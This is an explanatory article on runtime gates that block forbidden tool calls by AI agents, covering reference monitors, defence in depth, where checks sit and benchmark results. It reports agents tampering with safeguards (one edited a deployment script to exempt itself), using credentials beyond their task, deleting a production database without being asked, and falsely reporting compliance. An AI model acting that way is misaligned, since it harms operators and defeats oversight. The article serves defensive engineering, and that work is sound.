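# Runtime gates that raise errors on forbidden AI outputs in safety-critical software

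## What a runtime gate is

A runtime gate is ordinary program code that sits between an AI system and the things the system can affect. While the software is running, the gate checks each action the AI system proposes against a rule. If the rule permits the action, it goes ahead. If the rule forbids it, the gate raises an error, which stops the routine before it reaches the line that would carry out the action and reports the problem to the code that started the routine.

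The case for such a gate is strongest in safety-critical software. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) defines safety-critical systems as those whose failure would cause loss of life, damage to property or other unacceptable harm, such as pollution. Examples include aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plants. In commercial aviation, designers must show that the aircraft stays safe under any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours, and a large neural network is usually too complex for anyone to prove this about it. Hobbs and colleagues therefore describe designs that put a checker between the unverified controller and the machine. Engineers verify the checker, which is easier because it only has to keep the machine safe, not make it perform well. They can later replace the controller without verifying the checker again.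 Hobbs and colleagues hold that the checker adds confidence, but that engineers still need some confidence in the controller itself.

### From text to effect

A language model produces text and cannot by itself send an email or open a valve. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can call software tools to act. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as selecting the calls and putting them in order. The harness is the ordinary program around the model. It supplies the model's input, carries out the calls and returns the results. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from the AI company Anthropic, points out that anyone who tests "an agent" is testing the harness and the model together.

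A tool call is a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says the model "never runs anything on its own". The harness sends the model the user's message and a description of the available tools, and the model replies with a tool call. The harness reads the name and arguments from the call, runs the matching code and sends back the result. The model then makes another call or finishes. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same sequence and says the code runs "on the application side".

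In every round, the harness receives the proposed action as data before it has any effect. A gate can check the action at that point.

A gate in the application's code cannot block every tool call. Anthropic runs its web search and code execution tools on its own servers, and the application is usually notified of such a call after it has finished, too late for the gate to block it.

### An invented example

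Imagine a hospital where an AI assistant proposes settings for infusion pumps, the machines that deliver a drug into a patient's vein at a controlled rate. The hospital, the assistant and its tool are all invented. The tool is `set_rate(patient, drug, ml_per_hour)`. A call in the format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* documents, with a name, an identifier and an input, would look like this:

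```
{ "name": "set_rate",
  "id": "call_41",
  "input": { "patient": "P-207", "drug": "morphine", "ml_per_hour": 6 } }
```

A harness without a gate would pass those three arguments straight to the pump. A gate puts a few lines in between:

```
def gated_set_rate(patient, drug, ml_per_hour):
    limit = prescribed_maximum(patient, drug)     # from hospital records
    if limit is None or ml_per_hour > limit:
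        raise ForbiddenAction("no prescription, or rate above its limit")
    pump.set_rate(patient, drug, ml_per_hour)
```

Only the last line controls the pump, and it runs only if a prescription exists and the rate is within the prescribed limit. The limit comes from the hospital's records. If it came from the model's text, an error by the model or manipulation by an attacker could produce a false limit along with the false rate. The code does not use the model's reasons for requesting that rate.

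### Instructions, filters, schemas and gates

The hospital has other ways to restrain its assistant, and people often confuse them with a gate. The simplest is a prompt-level instruction, a rule such as "never exceed the prescribed rate" that the model receives as text and may or may not follow. In *ConfGuard*, a study of agents that schedule machine maintenance, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) argue that prompt-level defences are weak because they act on the model's inputs and not its actions, so hostile text gets past them if it is persuasive enough. In the experiments in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), the prompt-level defences tested varied from model to model and attackers could bypass them, while a monitor outside the model rejected every forged record and stopped every deletion outside the permitted scope.

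A text filter scans what the model writes for forbidden words or topics. This suits a chatbot, which only produces text, but an agent also takes actions, and its text may not match what it did. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by saying it has booked a flight, when the real outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. In the hospital, a filter could pass "I have adjusted the pump as requested" while the pump ran at ten times the prescribed rate, and could block a useful warning because it contained the phrase "lethal dose".

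Schema validation is closer to a gate, and programmers often put the two next to each other in the code. It checks that an output has the required fields, types and ranges, but not whether the action is permitted. A schema for `set_rate` might require two strings and a positive number and forbid any other fields; the sample schema in OpenAI's *Functions* also forbids extra fields. The `set_rate` schema would reject a call with the word "six" as its rate but accept a correctly formatted call for a fatal rate. The Model Context Protocol, a standard through which agents connect to tools, lists validation and access control as separate requirements. Its first version, Model Context Protocol (2024), requires any server that offers tools to "validate all tool inputs" and to implement access controls. The revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), keeps both requirements.

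A gate applies a policy rule, which is a condition on the action and on the current state of the world. Suppose the assistant sends the same `set_rate` call at noon and at one o'clock, and a doctor lowers the prescription in between. The gate should allow the first call and block the second, but schema validation can't distinguish them because their contents are identical.

### How a gate goes wrong

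A gate can admit an action that the policy forbids, which is a miss, or refuse an action that the policy permits, which is a false block. A false block can also cause harm, for example by denying a higher infusion rate to a patient in pain who needs it. Operators who meet too many false blocks turn the gate off. Arunkumar and colleagues give nuisance alarms as the reason that condition monitoring gets switched off in industry, and they built their monitor so that the operator chooses the false-alarm rate in advance. In tests on turbofan engine data with a target of 5 per cent, the monitor sent 2.7 per cent of clean sensor readings to a human.

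A gate can work correctly and still let a harmful action through, because it cannot enforce a requirement that nobody wrote into its policy. This is true of the monitor in *Agenra* (2026), a system for authorising agents' tool calls, and of any other gate. Arunkumar and colleagues describe an agent that calls a permitted tool with data from a trusted source and reports that a healthy machine has three cycles of life left. Many existing monitors would allow the call, because their rules cover only which tools an agent may call and where its data came from. ConfGuard adds a rule from physics: a machine's remaining life never goes up, and it falls by at most one cycle per cycle of use. However, tests showed that attacks still succeed if they leave a work order's urgency unchanged and corrupt its other fields.

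A gate is sometimes unable to run its check, for example because the hospital's prescription database is offline. A fail-closed gate then blocks the action, while a fail-open gate allows it. The pump code above is fail-closed as long as a failed lookup raises an error, because the error stops the routine before the last line. If a programmer wraps the lookup in code that catches all errors and continues, the gate becomes fail-open, quite possibly without the programmer noticing.

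### Where the idea comes from

Computer security researchers had worked out the basic design by 1972. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it commissioned a study of how to stop a malicious user who already had a legitimate account. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) based its solution on a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The list can be drawn as a table with users and programs as rows, files and devices as columns, and the permitted operations in the cells.

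Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism. Nobody may be able to tamper with it, since a check that a user can alter protects nothing. The system must invoke it every time, because any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and needs the same scrutiny. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody has grounds to certify the system.

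Anderson checked a commercial machine, the HIS 635 running the GCOS III operating system, against these conditions. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But programs had to go through the operating system's supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with that confinement turned off. If the supervisor itself is counted as the checking mechanism, then the mechanism was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, too long for anyone to analyse.

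The same conditions apply to AI agents. *Agenra* lets the agent submit calls for execution but not change the policy or issue approvals, and a core whose functions have formal proofs does the checking. *Kairos* (2026) addresses the requirement to check every action, and warns that a monitor placed where the harness dispatches tools covers only the actions the agent declares. Arunkumar and colleagues write that agent defences "have settled on" a monitor outside the model, patterned on operating-system security. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and rank runtime monitoring as the most mature way to enforce safety on agents, but they note that its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences.

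Three years after Anderson's study, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles, offered as warnings rather than absolute rules. Two restate Anderson's conditions. Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small and simple, because ordinary use will not reveal its security flaws. Complete mediation means checking every access, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance, and being suspicious of any scheme that saves time by reusing an earlier result. For example, a pump gate that stored the morning's approval would keep using it after the doctor changed the prescription.

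Least privilege means giving each program only the powers its job requires, and separation of privilege means requiring two keys even where one might be enough, as with a bank's safe-deposit box. The other principles are that a design should not depend on secrecy, that users should share as little mechanism as possible, and that the protection should be easy enough for people to use correctly.

The remaining principle, fail-safe defaults, is the most relevant to writing a gate. Saltzer and Schroeder advise designers to list what is permitted and refuse everything else. A mistake in such a list tends to cause a false block, which somebody soon complains about. If the list instead names what is forbidden, a mistake tends to cause a miss, which may go unnoticed for a long time. The pump code follows this advice when it refuses a drug for which it finds no prescription.

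Refusing an output can be unsafe when software controls a physical system. Saltzer and Schroeder could call refusal the safe outcome because they had files in mind. If a gate refuses a new pump rate, the pump keeps running at the old rate, which may be wrong. Hobbs and colleagues open with an F-16 diving towards the ground while its pilot is unconscious. The aircraft needs a backup controller to pull it up.

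Their paper also describes the protected subsystem, which is closer to a modern gate than Anderson's table is. The table records only kinds of access, but an owner might want a file to be opened only on weekdays between nine and four, or changed only if two users agree. A protected subsystem is a set of programs that provides the only route to some data, so it can apply any rule a programmer can write. A gate around `set_rate` controls access to a pump in the same way.

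Programmers of critical software adopted run-time checks for a different reason, to catch their own mistakes. An assertion is a line of code that checks a condition the programmer believes must hold and signals a failure if it does not. *The Power of 10* (Holzmann, 2006), a set of ten coding rules from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), calls for at least two assertions per function on average. Assertions must not change anything in the program, and when one fails, the code must take an explicit recovery action, such as returning an error to its caller. Another rule requires every function to check that all the parameters it receives are valid. JPL later named the ten rules as one of the two main sources of its institutional coding standard for C.

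It would be a mistake to write a gate as an assertion, although the two look similar in code. Holzmann reserves assertions for conditions that should never arise in real use, and allows programmers to disable them after testing where speed matters. Forbidden tool calls from an agent are to be expected, and a gate has to stay on for as long as the agent can act. Python has a standard option that removes every `assert` statement from a program, which is one reason the pump code uses `raise`.

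### Defence in depth

No one in these fields relies on a single check. Using several layers of protection is called "defense in depth", a term that comes from the military. In the First World War, the French and German armies dug deep systems of connected trenches so that a breakthrough at the front would not decide the battle. According to *Defense in Depth*, a short history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the engineers of the wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford spoke of "lines of defense", and the phrase "defense in depth" seems to have entered nuclear work there in 1958. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, applied it to civilian reactors in a 1965 letter to Congress. The idea had already appeared in an official 1957 report on reactor accidents, quoted in NRC (2016), which held that even the destruction of a core would not endanger the public "unless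 two additional lines of defense were also breached".

People have not always defined defense in depth consistently since then, as Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) acknowledge in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*. The glossary entry in NRC's *Defense-in-depth* gives a workable definition. It calls for several independent and redundant layers, so that safety never depends on one layer alone, however robust it is. Independence is hard to achieve. Suppose the invented pump has a built-in limit as well as the gate. If both take their figure from the same prescription record, a single typing error in that record defeats both.

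## How a gate differs from an instruction in the prompt

The hospital could write its rule about pump rates as a sentence in the assistant's prompt or as the comparison `ml_per_hour > limit` in the code that drives the pump. The policy is the same, but only the comparison determines whether the pump changes speed.

A language model computes how likely each possible continuation of its input is, and the software around it picks one, usually with some randomness. An instruction in the prompt is one part of that input, alongside the user's request, the patient's notes, the results of earlier tool calls and any text an attacker has planted in a document. The instruction makes some continuations less likely, and good training can make them very unlikely, but the model can still produce the forbidden tool call. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes prompting as a shift in the distribution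 over an agent's possible paths, which makes undesirable paths rarer but doesn't eliminate them.

A gate checks the tool call the model produced, without changing the model's output probabilities. The same call in the same state gets the same result on every run. This is useful only if the call cannot reach the pump without passing through the gate. If the harness only offers the agent a "check the policy" tool and relies on the agent to use it first, the agent can skip the check, which is then just another instruction. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* calls this voluntary compliance, and reserves "enforced" for designs in which every proposed action must pass through the check before it executes.

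Repeatability also has a drawback, because if a programmer reverses the comparison, the gate makes the same mistake every time. Testing will find this mistake more easily than it finds a model's occasional lapse, but someone has to test the gate.

### Small rates over many actions

Suppose an agent breaks a certain rule in 1 per cent of its actions. The chance that it keeps the rule in one action is 0.99, and the chance that it keeps the rule in 100 independent actions is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.37. The chance of at least one violation is therefore

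1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63,

or about 63 per cent. For a violation rate *p* and *n* actions the formula is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 1 per cent, the agent reaches even odds of a violation after 69 actions. A model ten times as reliable has a 10 per cent chance of a violation in 100 actions, and is back at 63 per cent after 1,000.

Independence here means that every action carries the same 1 per cent risk, whatever happened in the others. Real violations tend to cluster, because some requests lead a model to break the rule nearly every time and others never do. With the same 1 per cent average, the chance of at least one violation in 100 actions can range from 1 per cent, if the agent breaks the rule in all 100 or in none, to 100 per cent, if every batch of 100 contains exactly one violation. In all these cases, a hospital that makes 10,000 pump changes a year should expect about 100 violations over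 the long run, however they cluster.

An attacker who finds a wording that works can use it again, so the rate measured on ordinary requests no longer applies.

### How well current models follow written rules

The strongest models now resist almost every direct attempt to override their instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a 99.99 per cent success rate at resisting users who try to override higher-ranking instructions in tests. When the hostile instruction is in outside content that the agent reads, the rate is 99.79 per cent, up from 96.23. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 330 tries at the 99.79 per cent rate.

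Violations also happen with no attacker present. OpenAI had the model redo the last turn of 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work, using simulated tools. A monitor flagged 34 of the results, or 0.063 per cent, for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73 flags. The monitor is itself a model and can err, so these rates are rough. If the 0.063 per cent rate is accurate and tasks are independent, the chance of at least one such flag in 1,000 tasks is 47 per cent.

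In one of the flagged cases, a safeguard allowed production deployments only from the main branch. The agent edited the deployment script to make an exception and then tried to deploy. Anderson's first condition, that nobody can tamper with the check, applies to the agent as well as to outside attackers.

The same system card contains a fairly clean measurement of the effect of one written rule. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put GPT-6 Astra in simulations of hard cybersecurity challenges where internet access seemed to have been left open by accident. When the stated scope of the exercise did not mention the internet, the model went after out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent). When the scope ruled the internet out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4 per cent). It is hard to know how far this applies to real systems, because the model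 often reasoned that its surroundings might be simulated.

Where a rule appears also affects how often a model breaks it. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 workplace scenarios in which an agent cannot finish its task without breaking a rule, for example by sending a payment that lacks an approval. In one version, the user states the rule in the request. In another, the same rule is in an internal document referenced in the task, and everything else in the environment is identical. Across 12 open models, agents broke the rule in 4.7 per cent of runs when the user stated it and 32.2 per cent when it was in the document.

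Lee and colleagues then added a sentence to the harness telling the agent not to stop until the work was done, along with automatic reminders whenever it did stop. The violation rates rose to 8.5 and 43.6 per cent. With these additions, 98.3 per cent of the document-rule violations came after the rule had appeared in a tool's output. A judge model read a sample of 98 of these violations and found that in 87 the agent had written down the rule in its reasoning before acting. The agent most often gave the user's goal as its reason for going ahead.

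The models' rates on document rules under pressure ranged from 1.0 per cent for GLM 5.3 to 89.7 per cent for gpt-oss-120b. These figures are far higher than ordinary office work would produce, because every scenario with a rule forces a conflict between the task and the rule. They apply to the situation people write safety rules for, where the rule gets in the way of the job.

*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, on requests to use a permitted tool in a forbidden way, such as transferring more than the allowed amount. The agent carried out a forbidden call in 98.5 per cent of these episodes when it had not seen the policy, and in 14.8 per cent when the policy was in its prompt. The policy also led the agent to refuse 8.8 per cent of legitimate requests. An instruction can therefore lead to the same two errors as a gate, the miss and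 the false block.

Company policies are usually much longer than that. In *HANDBOOK.md*, Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026) gave agents routine office work in 65 simulated company environments, each with its own handbook of 20 to 124 pages. Ordinary programs checked the resulting files, mailboxes and calendars. In July 2026 the best of 30 model configurations met every criterion in 36.2 per cent of trials. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* leaderboard page now shows three newer models tied at 52.3 per cent. About 28 per cent of the criteria concern forbidden actions, and an agent can also fail a trial by leaving out a required step, so a failed trial doesn't necessarily mean the agent broke a rule.

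The individual failures are more informative than the scores. In one task, the handbook allows only two named people to authorise a dismissal, but a vice-president who isn't on the list orders one by email. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every trial that Panavas and colleagues examined. In one trial, it searched for written authorisation from the two named people, found none, and went ahead. In another task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to confirm that a manager had approved a $7,500 item. It found that the approval came from a junior analyst's account, then mixed up the two people in its reasoning and cleared the item.

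Panavas and colleagues conclude that a few lines of code could answer either question by comparing the approver's identity with a list, and they recommend turning such policies into deterministic checks on tool calls. They also found that in nearly every failed run, the agent ended by confidently reporting that it had followed the handbook.

Sometimes a model has the rule but not the facts needed to apply it. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) put an organisation's rules in the prompt but withheld details about the particular entities they applied to. Violations fell from 286 to 122 of 300 risky cases, so the rules helped even though the agent could not fully apply them. In cases like the remaining 122, following the rules more closely may not help. The hospital assistant has the same problem at one o'clock, when the doctor has lowered the prescription but the model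 still has the noon figure in its context. The gate reads the new figure from the records.

### An airline experiment with and without gates

Unlike these tests, *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) puts a gate behind an instructed agent and measures the difference it makes. It uses the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer under a written company policy. After each conversation, the benchmark checks whether the database is in the correct state.

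The airline's tools are policy-permissive, meaning they execute any well-formed call, even one the policy forbids. The cancellation tool, for instance, may check only that a reservation exists before cancelling it, even if the policy forbids this because of the fare class or because the passenger has already flown part of the trip. A self-enforcing tool checks such conditions and returns an error when they fail. When a permissive tool executes a forbidden call, the agent gets no error and the transcript looks clean, but the database is wrong. In 78 per cent of the failures that Reddy and colleagues observed with gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old model, no tool raised an error.

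They wrote four gates, each a short Python function that reads the proposed call and the database and changes nothing:

- The first blocks a cancellation unless the reservation qualifies under the fare, timing, insurance and flown-segment rules.
- The second blocks baggage updates that misprice free bags or remove bags against the policy.
- The third blocks any change to the number of passengers, which the policy never allows.
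- The fourth blocks a write to any record that the agent has not yet read in the session.

When a gate blocks a call, the agent receives the reason instead of a result. The design is fail-open, so if a gate crashes, the call goes through. The researchers preferred this to having crashes cause new false blocks.

Each version of the system ran all 50 tasks five times. gpt-4o-mini succeeded in 74 of 250 trials (29.6 per cent) without gates and 105 (42.0 per cent) with them. The gain of 12.4 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.0 to 21.2. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 15 new random seeds per task, success rose from 30.8 per cent without gates to 43.1 per cent with them, almost the same gain.

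The success rate improved mainly on the 26 tasks where at least one gate refused a call, rising from 13.8 to 33.1 per cent. On the other 24 tasks it rose from 46.7 to 51.7 per cent, a change that could easily be chance. On eight tasks with many violations of this type, the gain was 30 percentage points, so the measured benefit of gates depends on how the tasks are chosen.

The repeated trials also show that an agent's results on the same task were far from independent. If every attempt at every task had a 29.6 per cent chance of success, an agent would succeed on all five attempts for about 0.2 per cent of tasks. Without gates, it did so for 8.0 per cent, because some tasks were easy for the model and others nearly impossible. With gates, it did so for 26.0 per cent.

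In one task, a customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. In tests with gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4.1, the versions with gates solved it in 16 of 16 attempts, and the versions without gates solved it at most once in 16. The gate reads the booking from the database, so the customer's story doesn't affect it. Reddy and colleagues argue that a firmer prompt could not help here, because the model is mistaken about the facts, not the rule.

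The researchers also tested a stronger model, gpt-5.2, whose success rate rose from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent. At least one gate refused a call in 43 of its 250 trials, so this model was still attempting forbidden writes. But the confidence interval for the increase runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points, and there was no replication. The researchers call the result suggestive. OpenAI has since replaced the model several times.

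Then they audited each gate. They counted a refusal as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoids the blocked write, and as a false block if the reference solution performs it. Precision is the share of refusals that were correct. The audit also covers a fifth candidate gate, for basic economy fares, which was not part of the final four.

| Gate | Refusals | Correct | False blocks | Precision |
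|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 | 0 | 100% |
| Read before write | 90 | 70 | 20 | 78% |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 40 | 5% |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 3 | 83% |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 0 | 100% |

The cancellation gate accounts for nearly all of the gain. Removing it from the set of five lowered the success rate, while removing any one of the others raised it. The baggage gate was as deterministic as the cancellation gate, but 40 of its 42 refusals blocked actions the agent should have taken.

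The researchers tested the method's limits with two negative controls, tests in which they expected gates to add little. The first used the benchmark's retail tasks, whose tools already enforce the policy, so the gates duplicated existing checks. Success on eight tasks fell from 40 to 37 of 64 trials, a drop that could be due to chance. The researchers traced most of it to a bug that made a gate block corrected retries that the tool would have accepted. The second control was the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models make correct tool calls. A gate there never fired in 200 entries, because bad calls generally return errors anyway. If a tool's owner can build the policy into the tool, a separate gate for the same rule is redundant.

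Both versions of the agent had the policy in writing, so the experiment measured what gates add to an ordinary prompt. Reddy and colleagues did not test whether stating the four gated rules more forcefully in the prompt would have produced some of the same gain. Nor did they separate the effect of the block from that of the message that comes with it. An agent that reads "this fare is not eligible for cancellation" has received a timely instruction. Part of the gain in task success may come from that message, although only the gate guarantees that the blocked write did not happen.

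The gates also had an advantage they would not have in a new deployment, because the researchers wrote them from the same policy that the tasks test and tried them on those tasks. The replication used new seeds on the same tasks. The researchers looked for a second benchmark with suitable tools and rules but did not find one, so the positive result comes from a single benchmark about a fictional airline.

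### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Crane, the company's founder, described the event the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a mismatched credential. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used a single request to the hosting company, Railway, to delete a storage volume in nine seconds.

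Cursor's system prompt and PocketOS's project configuration both contained rules against this kind of action. When Crane asked the agent why it had acted, it listed the rules it had broken, including those against guessing and against running destructive commands that the user had not requested.

That reply is weak evidence about what happened inside the model, though Crane treats it as a confession. The model wrote it afterwards, in answer to a question, and Panavas and colleagues found that agents' reports on their own conduct were the least reliable part of the record. The rule the agent quoted forbids destructive *git* commands, which act on a project's version history, and the deletion was a web request. A sensible engineer would apply the rule to the deletion anyway, but a gate that checked only for git commands would also have missed it.

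The model guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it used a credential that nobody had given it for this task. Neither error would have destroyed anything without the conditions around it. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could also delete volumes. Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it commands, carried out the deletion with no confirmation step. The backups that PocketOS relied on were stored in the same volume as the data, so they were deleted too.

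Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, matches most of this. Abdelwahab adds that Railway's dashboard already held the same deletion for 48 hours, during which a user could undo it, while the API deleted immediately. Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers, but Abdelwahab describes narrower types that existed at the time. Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation flow did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path led to a token with too much access.

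Crane wrote his post while the data still seemed lost and the company was running on a three-month-old backup. Railway later recovered the database, as both sides confirmed to Leib (*'Rogue' AI agent from SF-based Cursor goes haywire, deletes database*, 2026). Deletions through the API now wait 48 hours too.

Like the airline's cancellation tool, the API received an authenticated, well-formed request and executed it. Crane concludes that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing", and wants enforcement in the API, the token system and the code that handles deletions. A token limited to web domains would have stopped this request whatever the model had written, and a 48-hour delay would have made the deletion reversible. A gate inside Cursor might not have worked, because it would have had to recognise a deletion inside a general-purpose shell command.

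### What instructions are still for

Many rules have no test that code can run. *ActPlane* (2026), which enforces policies on agents through the operating system, drew its test rules from 607 policies that an operating system can enforce, and excluded policies that are purely about meaning and have no effect the system can observe. For example, a hospital might tell its assistant to raise any doubt about a patient's notes with a nurse, or to explain a proposed change in plain words. Comparing a number with a limit can't check either duty. Other policies could be written as code but so far exist only as prose. Shang and colleagues give this as their reason for training a model to judge tool calls, and add that complete executable checks can be used directly where they exist.

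An instruction can also cover cases its author did not foresee, as the git rule should have at PocketOS. Models apply instructions to such cases unreliably, but a gate does not cover them at all.

Instructions in the prompt also reduce how often the gate has to refuse a call. Based on figures from Shang and colleagues, a gate would receive at least one forbidden call in about 98 of every 100 hostile episodes if the agent had never seen the policy, but in about 15 of every 100 if the policy was in its prompt. Fewer refusals mean fewer interrupted tasks, which matters because an agent may repeat a refused call until the task fails, as gpt-4o-mini did on one of the airline tasks. If the gate's rules have a gap, the instruction may also be the only protection left.

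*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) uses the name "Pretty Please" for enforcement that relies on asking the model, and advises against it wherever a policy is definite enough for a hard mechanism to enforce. The hospital's maximum rate is a number in a database, so the gate should enforce it. The prompt should also state the rule so that the assistant rarely proposes a rate the gate has to refuse.

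## Where the check sits and which actions it sees

The gate around `set_rate` applies the hospital's rule only to pump changes made through `set_rate`. If the assistant can also run shell commands, and some program on the same machine can send messages to the pump, the assistant can use that program to change the pump's speed without running the gate.

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and works out which of them a check covers from each commonly used position. The paper calls an action checked if it crosses the point where the check runs, bypassed if it does not, and prevented if something outside the policy, such as a firewall, blocks it. An action counts as checked even if the gate decides wrongly about it.

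### Framework, proxy, tool and operating system

An agent framework is a library of ready-made harness code, and a gate there runs just before the harness carries out a tool call. This position offers the most context. *Agentao* (2026), which describes one such framework, defines its gate as a function

D: T × A × Σ × P → {ALLOW, PROMPT, DENY},

where T stands for the tools, A for the possible arguments, Σ for the state of the run and P for the policy in force. PROMPT means that the harness asks for confirmation first. Many coding agents let users add a gate here through hooks, which are points where the harness runs the user's own code. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) lists hooks in OpenHands, Codex, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Windsurf.

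Toyoda and colleagues count five of the 15 paths as covered by a gate in the harness. The gate can approve the start of a program, but nothing checks what the program does after the call returns. Anyone who can edit the harness's code or settings can change the gate, including the application's developers and sometimes the agent.

How much the gate can read also depends on how specific the tools are. *Tether* (2026), which presents a policy engine for monitoring agents, gives the example of a rule against uploading a file copied from a list of servers. The rule can be exact if the agent has separate tools for writing and copying files, but only approximate if it has a general shell tool, because each event is then a line of command text. The pump gate is easy to write because `set_rate` has three labelled arguments.

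A proxy is a separate program that relays requests between the harness and the tools. It can read the whole request, including the tool's name and arguments, but not the conversation unless the harness includes it. A proxy for tools reached over HTTP covers one of the 15 paths, or three if the deployment also routes local tool servers through it. But the hospital's security team can run the proxy and change its rules without involving the people who build the agents.

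A check inside the tool runs in the code that makes the change, such as the server that controls the pumps. It receives every request to that tool, whether an agent, a second agent or a nurse's own program sent it, and it can read the tool's current data directly. It cannot access what the user asked for or what the agent did with other tools. Only the tool's owner can change the check, so a hospital that uses someone else's tool depends on that owner to be careful. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, cites a study of 1,899 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol that found traditional security vulnerabilities in 7.2 per cent of them.

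The lowest position on the agent's own machine is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which programs must go through to open a file, start another program or use the network. A check there could cover 13 of the 15 paths. The exceptions are work that stays inside the harness's memory and, depending on the set-up, jobs that the agent hands to a scheduler to run later. But the kernel handles only file paths, network addresses and processes. A check there could detect that some process had opened a connection to the pump's address, but not that the message contained a request for 6 ml per hour, or which tool call it came from. The check would also pick up activity from unrelated programs, and the machine's administrators would control it. Firewalls and cloud permissions, which sit further out, have much the same strengths and weaknesses.

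Toyoda and colleagues tested part of this analysis by replaying 15 fixed actions, with no language model involved, and comparing each check's own log with an independent record from the kernel. Seven of the actions were tool calls. The other eight wrote files, started programs, opened network connections or read credentials directly. A gate in the harness combined with a proxy checked all seven tool calls and none of the other eight actions. *ActPlane*, the kernel-level system, checked seven of the eight direct actions but none of the tool calls, which its hooks did not cover. The researchers did not run the two together, but if each covered the same actions as it did alone, the pair would check 14 of the 15.

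Adding a second check above the kernel would not have had that effect. Five of the 15 paths bypass both the harness and the proxy, so combining those two only gives the gate more information about the same actions. The experiment tested only four of the 15 paths, and the results for the rest come from analysis. Toyoda and colleagues also found that most of the products they classified place their checks in the positions with the narrowest coverage.

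### Coverage in OpenAI's Agents SDK

Coverage can vary just as much within one framework. OpenAI's Agents SDK is an open-source library for building agents, and its name for a check is a guardrail. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes three kinds:

| Guardrail | What it checks | Agents covered | Tools covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The user's initial message | The first agent in the chain | None |
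| Output | The final answer | The agent that produces it | None |
| Tool | The arguments before a call, the result after it | Any agent that calls the tool | Function tools with the guardrail attached |

A function tool is one that the developer makes from an ordinary function, as `set_rate` would be.

Suppose the hospital divides its assistant into three agents. The conversation passes from the first, which reads the nurse's request, to the second, which sets the pump, and then to the third, which writes a summary. Input guardrails run only on the first agent and output guardrails only on the agent that writes the final answer, so neither kind runs on the pump agent. An output guardrail on the third agent does run, but only after the pump has changed speed. Of the three kinds, only a tool guardrail on `set_rate` can check the rate in time. For workflows like this, OpenAI tells developers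 to put "validation next to the tool that creates the side effect".

Tool guardrails don't cover every tool. *Guardrails*, the SDK's guide for Python, lists the exceptions:

- handoffs, in which one agent passes the conversation to another
- tools that OpenAI hosts, including web search, file search, image generation, the code interpreter and hosted Model Context Protocol connections
- built-in tools that operate a computer, run shell commands or apply patches to files

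A developer can also turn a whole agent into a tool for another agent, but the function that does this has no direct setting for tool guardrails. OpenAI's JavaScript guide, *Guardrails*, likewise excludes hosted tools and the built-in computer, shell and patch tools. The library changes often, so developers need to check the list against their installed version. Version 0.26.0 came out on 24 November 2026, according to OpenAI's package page (2026).

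For some of the excluded actions, the SDK can pause a run before a sensitive call and return the pending call to the application, which approves or rejects it. OpenAI recommends this for shell commands, edits and sensitive calls over the Model Context Protocol. This also works after a handoff and inside nested agents. OpenAI lets "a person or policy" decide, so an application can run its own gate at that point. The application has to supply that gate because programs built on the SDK do not inherit the automatic review in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

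### An error that arrives after the action

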